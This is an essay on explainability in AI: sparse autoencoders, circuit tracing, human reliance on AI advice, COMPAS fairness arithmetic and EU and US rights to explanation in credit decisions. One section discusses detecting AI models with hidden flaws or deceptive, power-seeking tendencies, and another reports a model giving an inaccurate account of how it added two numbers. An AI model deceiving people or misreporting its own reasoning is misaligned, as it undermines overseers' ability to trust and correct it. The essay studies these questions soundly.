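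Researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity of the first. It turns the activity x into a long list of feature strengths fᵢ, none below zero, and then tries to rebuild the activity from the list. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding it. The second penalizes feature strength, so that most features are zero for any given word, and λ sets the balance between the two. People or other language models then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label.

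In 2024 Anthropic used this method to extract up to 34 million features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model brought the bridge into answers about other subjects. This was better evidence than the feature's label, because it showed that the feature affected what the model wrote.

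Circuit tracing connects features into an account of how a model reached one particular answer. Researchers build a replacement model in which readable features stand in for parts of the original network. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and discard the weakest connections. The remaining connections form a diagram that leads from the question to the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two main routes. On one, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a total near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a total ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached that answer,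 it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of adding.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so researchers have to check it against the original. In another example, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram included features for Texas. When they replaced these features in the original model with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

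Successes like these cover a small part of what a model does. Anthropic's replacement model gave the same next word as the original in only about half of cases, and its researchers said tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. Even in those examples, the diagrams captured only some of the computation and did not show how the model selected which earlier words to use. A person could need hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan file contains thousands of words.

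### Could a look inside certify a model?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that training may give a model tendencies that nobody intended, and that these are hard to find or rule out from its behaviour alone. He thinks interpretability research can eventually provide a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power, along with its other weaknesses. Developers would use it as doctors use a scan, to find a problem, treat it and look again. Amodei concedes that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, far beyond the 30 million or so that Anthropic had found, but hopes that interpretability will reliably detect most problems by 2027.

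He also mentions an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. It was a fair test of whether the tools can help, though the teams also had other methods and knew there was a flaw to find.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, in effect replied a month later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He thinks the field is worth pursuing as one layer of defence among several, but he doesn't expect it to give high confidence that a model is safe. The methods leave part of a network's activity unexplained, and that part could include a feature that matters, so finding no sign of deception is weak evidence that there is none. Sparse autoencoders had also disappointed his team in practice. A much simpler tool, which takes a weighted sum of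 the network's internal activity, detected harmful requests better.

Later results have not settled the matter in Amodei's favour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the prompt and observing what happens to the answer. Interpretability tools did not improve the explanations for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, even with written reasoning switched on. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute still held that other methods could not fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

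Amodei asks for a high probability of finding problems rather than a proof, so he and Nanda disagree mainly about how high it can get. The figure makes a large difference. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw and that a scan never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds 95 per cent of flaws, the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

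If a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw and a scan finds half of such flaws, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 5 per cent (0.05 / 0.95), which is only a modest improvement. Researchers can measure how often a scan detects flaws they planted themselves, but flaws that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find, and nobody knows how many of those a scan has missed. Until someone can estimate that number, researchers cannot use a clean scan to certify a model in the way Amodei hopes.

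Nanda's layers have a similar weakness, since they may all miss the same flaws. Two checks that each miss 30 per cent of flaws would together miss only 9 per cent if their failures were independent, but 30 per cent if they missed the same ones. Written reasoning, test results and internal analysis do at least draw on different evidence, so there is some reason to expect that they will not always fail together.

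Evidence of a problem is easier to act on than a failure to find one. If auditors traced a bank's refusals to a feature for ethnicity, and suppressing that feature changed the decisions, they would have good grounds for withdrawing the model, even if they understood little of the rest of the network.

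## Do explanations help people rely on AI when they should?

A faithful explanation may not help its reader decide when to accept a system's output. If a bank's software is right about 80 applicants in 100, a loan officer should ideally follow it for those 80 and overrule it for the other 20. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting correct output is under-reliance. An explanation might reduce both mistakes, but it might also reduce one but increase the other, for instance by making all the software's output more convincing.

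### Two kinds of mistake

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured the two mistakes separately in an experiment where 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All the participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. The language model GPT-5.1 advised each participant on 16 cars, and half of the participants also saw written explanations of the advice. Three car experts supplied the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right three times in four.

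| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Correct decisions overall | about 62% | about 65% |

The bottom row suggests that explanations helped, but the rows above it show that people mainly followed the advice more often. They accepted correct advice 4.7 percentage points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often. The second change could easily be chance, and so could the difference between the two, so there is no good evidence that explanations helped people tell right from wrong advice. If a is the share of advice that is correct, the gain in correct decisions is

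gain = 4.7 × a − 2.3 × (1 − a)

When the system is right 75% of the time (a = 0.75), the gain is about 3 points. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right only half the time, the gain would shrink to about 1 point, and if the system was right less than a third of the time, explanations would do harm.

Participants would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted all the advice. They overruled 30.5 per cent of it, and about two-thirds of what they overruled was correct. Under-reliance therefore caused more errors than over-reliance did, and anything that led them to accept more of the advice would have raised their scores.

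Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical specifications alone. These participants followed the overall advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although the researchers had arranged for the advice to be right equally often whether or not they agreed. Across all the cars, these participants overruled 35.8 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 41.9 per cent among participants who saw just the overall advice.

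The experiment recorded only final decisions, so some participants who "followed" the advice may have reached the same conclusion without it. Under the stricter definition that Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) use in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a person relies appropriately if she starts out wrong and adopts correct advice, or starts out right and rejects wrong advice. To apply this definition, researchers must ask for an answer before showing the advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment of this kind with dermatologists. Their accuracy rose by 3 percentage points after correct advice and fell by 7 after wrong advice. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 63 to 65 per cent, so the average alone would not have shown the harm from wrong advice.

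### Readable models and missed mistakes

Explanations might fail to help because they are unfaithful to the model, but readable models don't have this problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used four experiments with 3,800 participants to test whether readable models help people catch errors.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that added up weighted features. Some saw a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and floor area, and others saw a version with eight. Within each group, some could see the weights and others saw only the prediction. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

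In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each, and then estimated the prices of 12 more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. People who could see the weights were also worse at correcting the two bad predictions than people who could not.

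Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with prices closer to the US average and got much the same results. In the third experiment, they asked people for an estimate before showing them the model, which let them calculate the weight each person gave to its advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate)

Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing the model predict $1 million has given its advice a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to advice from the clear two-feature model as to advice from the eight-feature black box. However, people who saw the model's internal weights corrected its mistakes better than such people had in the first two experiments, possibly because they had looked at the apartment before the model.

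The fourth experiment tested this idea. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared. People had apparently missed the extra bathroom because they were focused on the numbers. The participants were members of the public, and a professional valuer might have noticed it without a note. But the experiments show that people can predict a model's output without being able to tell when it is wrong.

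### DARPA's studies and the evidence from medicine

Turek's 2021 presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)* summarizes the results of user studies in DARPA's explainable AI programme, which had about 12,700 participants. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need the help. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make performance worse. In one study, radiologists who saw example images were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

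Turek also reports that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases. This conflicts with the used-car experiment, where people shown explanations were not measurably better at overruling wrong advice. The presentation gives no effect sizes, and its summary combines many tasks and kinds of explanation, so it is weak evidence that explanations in general help people catch errors. Some of the explanations it covers may well have helped.

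Over-reliance can be severe even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 per cent with correct suggestions to 19.8 per cent with wrong ones, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers did not test explanations, but an explanation would have to be very effective to offset such large drops in accuracy.

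So far, explanations have added little in the better medical studies. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own and 87.7 per cent with AI predictions. Adding saliency maps raised this to 88.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a more favourable study, in which clinicians who saw explanations did better at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But the study combined both into one score, which can rise merely because people agree with the AI more often. The review also lists it as one of three studies in which clinicians sometimes relied on AI too much.

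The type of explanation may matter more than whether there is one. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarizes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tables of personal data and one with text. People did better overall when the AI's advice came with similar examples, but not when it came with highlights showing which inputs had mattered. Similar examples give people something to check the advice against. If a bank's software refused a woman a loan but showed that the three most similar borrowers had all repaid, the loan officer would have a reason to doubt the refusal. The explanation "debts too high" would give the officer no such reason, even if it accurately described what the software did.

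### What do hundreds of experiments show together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked small samples themselves. To compare different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which, apart from a correction for small samples, is

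g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But in the 54 experiments that also measured the AI alone, teams of people and AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar shortfall of 0.23 in their 2024 analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI.

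Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments that included explanations. This fits the used-car experiment. The AI tended to outperform people on decision tasks, so people who followed it more would improve without getting better at spotting its errors. Explanations may not have caused the larger gains, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the typical experiment gives people no chance to learn when the AI is right. They re-analysed the 74 studies from the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had a condition in which participants were told the correct answers as they went along. Teams given explanations but no such feedback did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). Teams given both seemed to do better than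 that partner (g = 0.3), but this estimate rests on 24 results and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could be responsible.

Feedback is a plausible remedy, but the apartment experiments suggest it has limits, because participants who had learned the real prices of ten apartments still missed the model's mistakes on unusual apartments. A loan officer would also get feedback slowly, and only on the loans the bank granted. Her situation is closer to the studies in which explanations were associated with poor results.

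### Does trusting a system mean no longer checking it?

Even a good explanation takes time to read, which is a problem for the idea that explanations build trust. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) treats trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. On this account, explainability fosters trust only if it justifies believing that a system is trustworthy and that belief leads people to monitor the system less. A doctor using dose-AI, the imagined system for calculating chemotherapy doses, might check it less because its fluent explanations reassured her, but her trust would be unjustified. If she had good reason to believe the system was trustworthy and still checked every dose, she would not be trusting it in this sense.

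Ferrario and Loi conclude that explainability does not contribute to a user's own trust in an AI system. This is plausible for explanations of single outputs, because a doctor who studies an explanation for every dose is monitoring the system rather than trusting it. She could check its reliability by comparing its doses with her own for a while, and then stop. But explanations might support patients' trust in the doctor and the system as a pair. Patients can reasonably feel safer if they know the doctor can question a strange dose, so their trust in the pair depends partly on her not trusting the system completely.

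*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* uses this difficulty to argue against pursuing explainability and trust together. An explanation improves a decision only if the decision-maker examines it critically. The paper adopts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude, a disposition to put doubts about reliability out of mind. A policy that doctors should both trust a system and scrutinize its explanations therefore requires them to hold incompatible attitudes towards the same thing. The paper suggests either redefining the two goals or having different people do the trusting and the scrutinizing.

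The conflict applies to any single decision, but people can divide their attention between decisions. A doctor might examine the first 200 doses closely and then only those for patients with damaged kidneys. This works only if she recognizes the cases that need attention. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the weights often missed such cases until they read a note pointing them out, and the radiologists became easy to mislead after only ten correct suggestions. A system that flags unusual cases may therefore help more than one that explains every case at the same length.

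Another reply is to aim for appropriate reliance instead of trust. Many researchers who write about "trust" mean only appropriate reliance, which doesn't require anyone to stop asking questions. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that help people understand the AI from those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. The second kind includes "cognitive forcing", such as requiring a doctor to commit to a diagnosis before she sees the system's. According to earlier research that Mishra and colleagues review, cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but demands more effort. A hospital would have to decide which cases justify that effort, because a doctor who works out every answer independently saves little time by using the system.

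### The team's record as evidence

If people and AI systems decide together, the record that matters is the record of the pair. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán start from what researchers call complementarity, which a team achieves when it makes fewer or less serious errors than either partner alone:

L(team) < min[L(human), L(AI)]

Here L is the average loss, a measure of error, over a set of cases with known answers. They propose treating past complementarity as a reliability indicator within computational reliabilism, alongside evidence about how well the team's methods meet scientific and professional standards. A patient who cannot judge her diagnosis would then have some reason to accept it if doctors using the same system in the same way had regularly outperformed both doctors alone and the system alone.

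Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge the measure's limits. It describes past cases, so it cannot show whether a doctor should follow the system today. A good average can hide worse results for some groups of patients. The measure also does not account for the size of the improvement or the time and training it requires, so they recommend reporting both.

Complementarity is also relative. A doctor who is right in 50 per cent of cases and a system that is right in 52 would achieve it by reaching 55 together. A team that was right in 98 per cent of cases would not achieve it if the system alone reached 99, even though this team is far more accurate than the first. Complementarity is therefore better evidence that the human and the system should work together than that their joint answer is right. Many current teams fail this test, since on average they do worse than the better partner alone.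 When the better partner is the AI, a hospital needs a reason other than accuracy to keep a doctor in charge.

### Explanations for other readers

Nearly all these experiments tested people who had to accept or reject an output immediately. Explanations also have other readers. Turek lists developers, who use them to find faults and modify a system, and regulators, who need to know whether its pattern of decisions meets legal requirements. *Attitudinal Tensions* similarly concedes that even if doctors no longer read a system's explanations, investigators can use them to trace how a malfunction happened, and patients can use them to contest a decision.

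These readers are in a better position than a loan officer with a queue of applicants. They can compare hundreds of explanations, spend days on one and test what it suggests by changing the input. A developer who sees that a classifier relies on the word "Posting" can remove the word and retrain the classifier, and every user then benefits without reading an explanation. Guided Zoom, a technique from DARPA's programme, uses explanations without anyone having to read them. It compares the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and uses the comparison to correct mistakes. It raised accuracy at identifying birds from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent, and aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent.

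Experts can misuse explanations too. In Krishna and colleagues' study, practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether explanations help auditors and developers. They could plant known faults in a set of models and compare how many faults people find with and without explanations.

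## Do fairness and accountability require an explanation?

A regulator can often tell from software's results whether it treats two groups equally, without any explanation of how it works. But a person whom the software has judged wants someone to answer for the decision in her own case. European and American law both give her some right to reasons, though neither gives her a full account of the computation.

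### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about group fairness concerns COMPAS, a risk-scoring program for US courts. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' records over the following two years. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who reoffended, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

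Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for black and white defendants. Among defendants with that rating, about the same share of each group went on to reoffend.

Both sides had their figures right, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that they were using different measures of fairness and that COMPAS could not have satisfied both. ProPublica wanted equal error rates, which is the separation test from the loan example. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags as high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low-risk. Northpointe wanted equal predictive value, which is the sufficiency test. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

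The conflict follows from counting. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The score correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Dividing the wrongly flagged by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, if the PPV is 0.7 and the FNR is 0.3 in both groups, and the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, the false positive rates are 0.3 and about 0.13.

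| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 ≈ 13% |

Someone who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating in group A as in group B. The designers could lower group A's false positive rate to 13 per cent and keep the PPV at 0.7, but the score would then miss 70 per cent of group A's reoffenders instead of 30 per cent. A useful score can avoid this conflict only if the base rates are equal or it never flags anyone wrongly.

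In Chouldechova's data, which covered 6,150 defendants, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, these base rates would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. The arithmetic therefore made some imbalance unavoidable, but it does not fully account for the imbalance that ProPublica found.

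Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff for "high risk", a score above 4 out of 10, was too low and preferred 7. Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at 7 as well. The higher cutoff also misses more reoffenders, and she cites estimates that missing one costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm.

### Choosing between the measures

Which measure matters more depends on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. The average difference between two groups is then

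(longest sentence − shortest sentence) × (difference in the share rated high-risk)

If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve about two months longer on average than such people in group B, since 12 × (0.30 − 0.13) ≈ 2. This happens even though the ratings have equal predictive value for both groups. But if a high-risk rating brings help, such as drug treatment or job training, a false positive does much less harm, and failing to help people who need it may be the bigger concern.

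The base rates can also be disputed, because a record of reoffending covers only the offences that the authorities know about. If police arrest black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing, and a score with equal predictive value will reproduce that part.

Explaining how COMPAS works would not have settled whether it was fair. Chouldechova's formula uses only counts of people, so it holds for a neural network, a judge's intuition and the simple rules that other researchers have fitted to the same data. She describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and someone has to decide which errors are worse before statistics can help.

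### What an outsider can measure

ProPublica did not need to know how COMPAS calculated its scores. It needed the scores, the defendants' race and their later records.

The obstacle to such measurements is more often the data than the model. A bank cannot compare ethnic groups if it does not know its applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity as a special category of data, which companies may process only in limited circumstances. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the AI Act to let companies that build or use AI systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including anonymized data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. They must also keep other parties from gaining access, which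 may make it harder for an independent auditor to repeat the measurement.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the amendment permits these checks for systems outside the high-risk category but does not require them. A company can therefore choose not to test such a system for discrimination, at least under this provision.

Even with good data, measuring a gap does not show what caused it. An auditor can try to rule out differences in income and debt by comparing only applicants with similar finances, and Chouldechova notes that all the fairness measures allow for such comparisons. But the samples shrink quickly. If the auditor divides 10,000 applicants into two groups, five bands of income and five bands of debt, each cell contains an average of 200 people. The auditor also has to guess which factors to compare, and a faithful explanation could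 help narrow them down.

Group measures can also miss a wrong done to one person. Suppose a bank mixes up the files of two women from the same group, both of whom would repay. It refuses the one it should have accepted and accepts the one it would have refused. The approval rates, error rates and predictive value stay the same, so an auditor who looked only at those figures would find nothing wrong. The woman who lost her loan would have to discover the mistake herself.

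### A ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone company refused a woman in Vienna a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The woman, whom the courts call CK, asked the agency how it had reached that result.

Her right to ask came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Where a contract or her consent permits such a decision, she can give her own view, contest the outcome and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

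The phone company made the decision, but the credit agency produced the score, so it was not obvious which of them had to answer for it. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a score can count as an automated decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this applies where a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter a contract. Without that ruling, both companies could have denied responsibility by saying they had only supplied or received a score.

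Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, and gave her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the agency provided nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the agency had done its duty. CK went back to court. The new court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check all this.

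In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), by contrast, the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result. However complex the system, the company must explain concisely and in plain terms the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can see which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either.

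"Actually applied" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. A plausible account of how credit scoring usually works would not be enough, nor would a post-hoc explanation that attributed the score to CK's debts if it had depended on her address. Yet the Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and if several changes would each have led to acceptance, a company could mention only the least embarrassing one.

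The expert's list suggests that the agency used something close to a scorecard, with a fixed value for each range of data. A lender using such a model can comply fairly easily. But the Court made no exception for neural networks that their operators cannot understand, so a lender with a deep neural network must either find an explanation method it can defend as faithful or use a simpler model.

### Secrets, and who gets to see them

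Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide the matter in advance. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much of it, if any, to disclose. The same procedure applies if the information includes other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores would have done.

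This answers the Viennese court's worry that a company could give a false explanation if nobody could check it, which would make the right worthless. A judge who has the formula can compare it with the explanation, even if CK never sees it. Schmidt and Blatt's certifiers would have a similar role. The judge or authority needs enough technical knowledge to make the comparison, and in CK's case the court had to appoint an expert.

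CK won an important ruling, but it came more than five years after the 2019 judgment in her favour, and few people would pursue a case for that long over a phone contract.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The GDPR right to contest applies to fully automated decisions. If a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at a score, the bank may argue that the right does not apply, although the SCHUFA ruling limits that argument. The AI Act covers more of these cases. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and she believes the decision has seriously harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New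 application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms.

The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that the right may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* covers an earlier stage, when a developer supplies a system to a bank. The developer must make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what could reduce its accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore requires evidence of reliability in every case,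 but it does not require every system to come with explanations, and it does not ban neural networks.

| Law | Who must answer | To whom | With what | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever makes the automated decision, including some credit agencies | The person affected | Procedure and principles actually applied | Since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Developer | Organization using the system | Accuracy, limits, guidance on interpreting output | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
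| AI Act, Article 86 | Organization using the system | The person affected | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision | From 2 August 2026, with some doubt |

The doubt arises from the 2026 amendments. Under the revised timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties of developers and users start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 13 is also in the postponed part of the Act. But Article 86 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026.

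People may therefore already have a right to explanations of decisions by high-risk systems, although the rules that define a high-risk system do not yet apply. An applicant refused credit could argue that the right covers credit scoring simply because the Act lists it as a high-risk use. Her bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules take effect. If the applicant is right, the bank must explain the system's role in the decision, even though the developer does not yet have to tell the bank how to interpret the system's output.

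According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, legislators postponed the duties because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce them. Even after the new date, a developer that lawfully sold a system before then can keep selling the same model without taking on the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives developers a reason to sell early and then avoid major improvements.

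### Reasons for refusal in American law

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks became a concern. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. It must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. These requirements apply to decisions made by people as well as by software. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible federal agency, pointed out that there is no exception for complex models.

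American law also requires faithfulness, since the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered. But it requires less detail than the CJEU does. According to the official commentary on the regulation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without telling her whether she has lived at her address for too short a time.

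The commentary allows several methods of identifying the main reasons for a denial based on a credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The choice of method can change which reasons the lender gives.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
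|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 21 | 30 |
| Payment record | 14 | 20 | 19 |
| Years in current job | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 44 | 51 | 61 |

Her largest shortfall is in payment record (6 points) when she is compared with people who just passed, and in income (10 points) when she is compared with all applicants. Both reasons are true, and the lender may lawfully put either first. Explanation methods for neural networks, such as SHAP, also give results that depend on the choice of comparison, but here the problem affects a model that anyone can read. The applicant would probably find the comparison with people who just passed more useful, since she wants to know what kept her from getting a loan.

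The American rule has a practical advantage over the European one. Lenders must contact every refused applicant, whereas CK had to know that she could request an explanation and then persist when the agency gave her a poor one. But an American lender can satisfy the rule with four short phrases, which may not be enough for the applicant to detect a mistake.

### Are people owed reasons, or good institutions?

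Those who think people are owed reasons can point to the CJEU's argument that a right to contest a decision means little to someone who does not know what produced it. The argument holds even for an accurate system, because a refused applicant cannot learn from a low error rate whether her own refusal was a mistake. The prisoner Smart and colleagues describe has the same complaint about his risk score.

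The alternative is to hold institutions responsible through testing, audits and redress. Its defenders can point to COMPAS, where journalists needed thousands of records to discover the difference in error rates. No defendant could have found it from an explanation of his own score, however faithful. A bank could likewise truthfully tell every refused applicant that their debts were too high while refusing twice as many creditworthy people from one group as from another. Relying on individuals also favors those with the time and confidence to complain, and a dishonest company can design explanations to hide its bias.

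Redress does not always require an explanation either. A bank could promise that a loan officer who has not seen the score will reassess any refused application from scratch. Hiding the score matters because the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions often followed them. Such a review would probably have got CK her phone contract without anyone explaining the formula to her. But the credit agency's assessment would have remained in use, and the next company to rely on it might have refused her too. To correct the agency's mistake, she had to know what information it held about her and how it had used it.

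The institutional approach also depends on working institutions. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the standards and authorities for checking them were not ready, while the GDPR right to an explanation was already in force. For now, a European applicant would be worse off if she gave up that right in exchange for audits.

The two approaches mostly protect against different wrongs, so the case for choosing one over the other is weak. Detecting discrimination between groups requires data on outcomes, which reasons given to individuals cannot replace. A person who has been misjudged needs access to her data, an accurate statement of what counted against her, and someone with the power to reverse the decision. She does not need to follow the network's computation. How much explanation she needs also depends on the remedy. A lender that offers a quick, independent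 reassessment can reasonably give shorter reasons than one whose refusals are final.

### When the system changes after the audit

An audit examines a system as it was on a particular day, but banks and hospitals regularly update their software. Suppose a bank tells an applicant in March that it would have accepted her if her debts had been 2,000 dollars lower. She repays 2,000 dollars, but the bank retrains its model in May and rejects her when she applies again in June. The March explanation was faithful, and the June one may be too, but neither shows why the bank rejected an application in June that it would have accepted in March.

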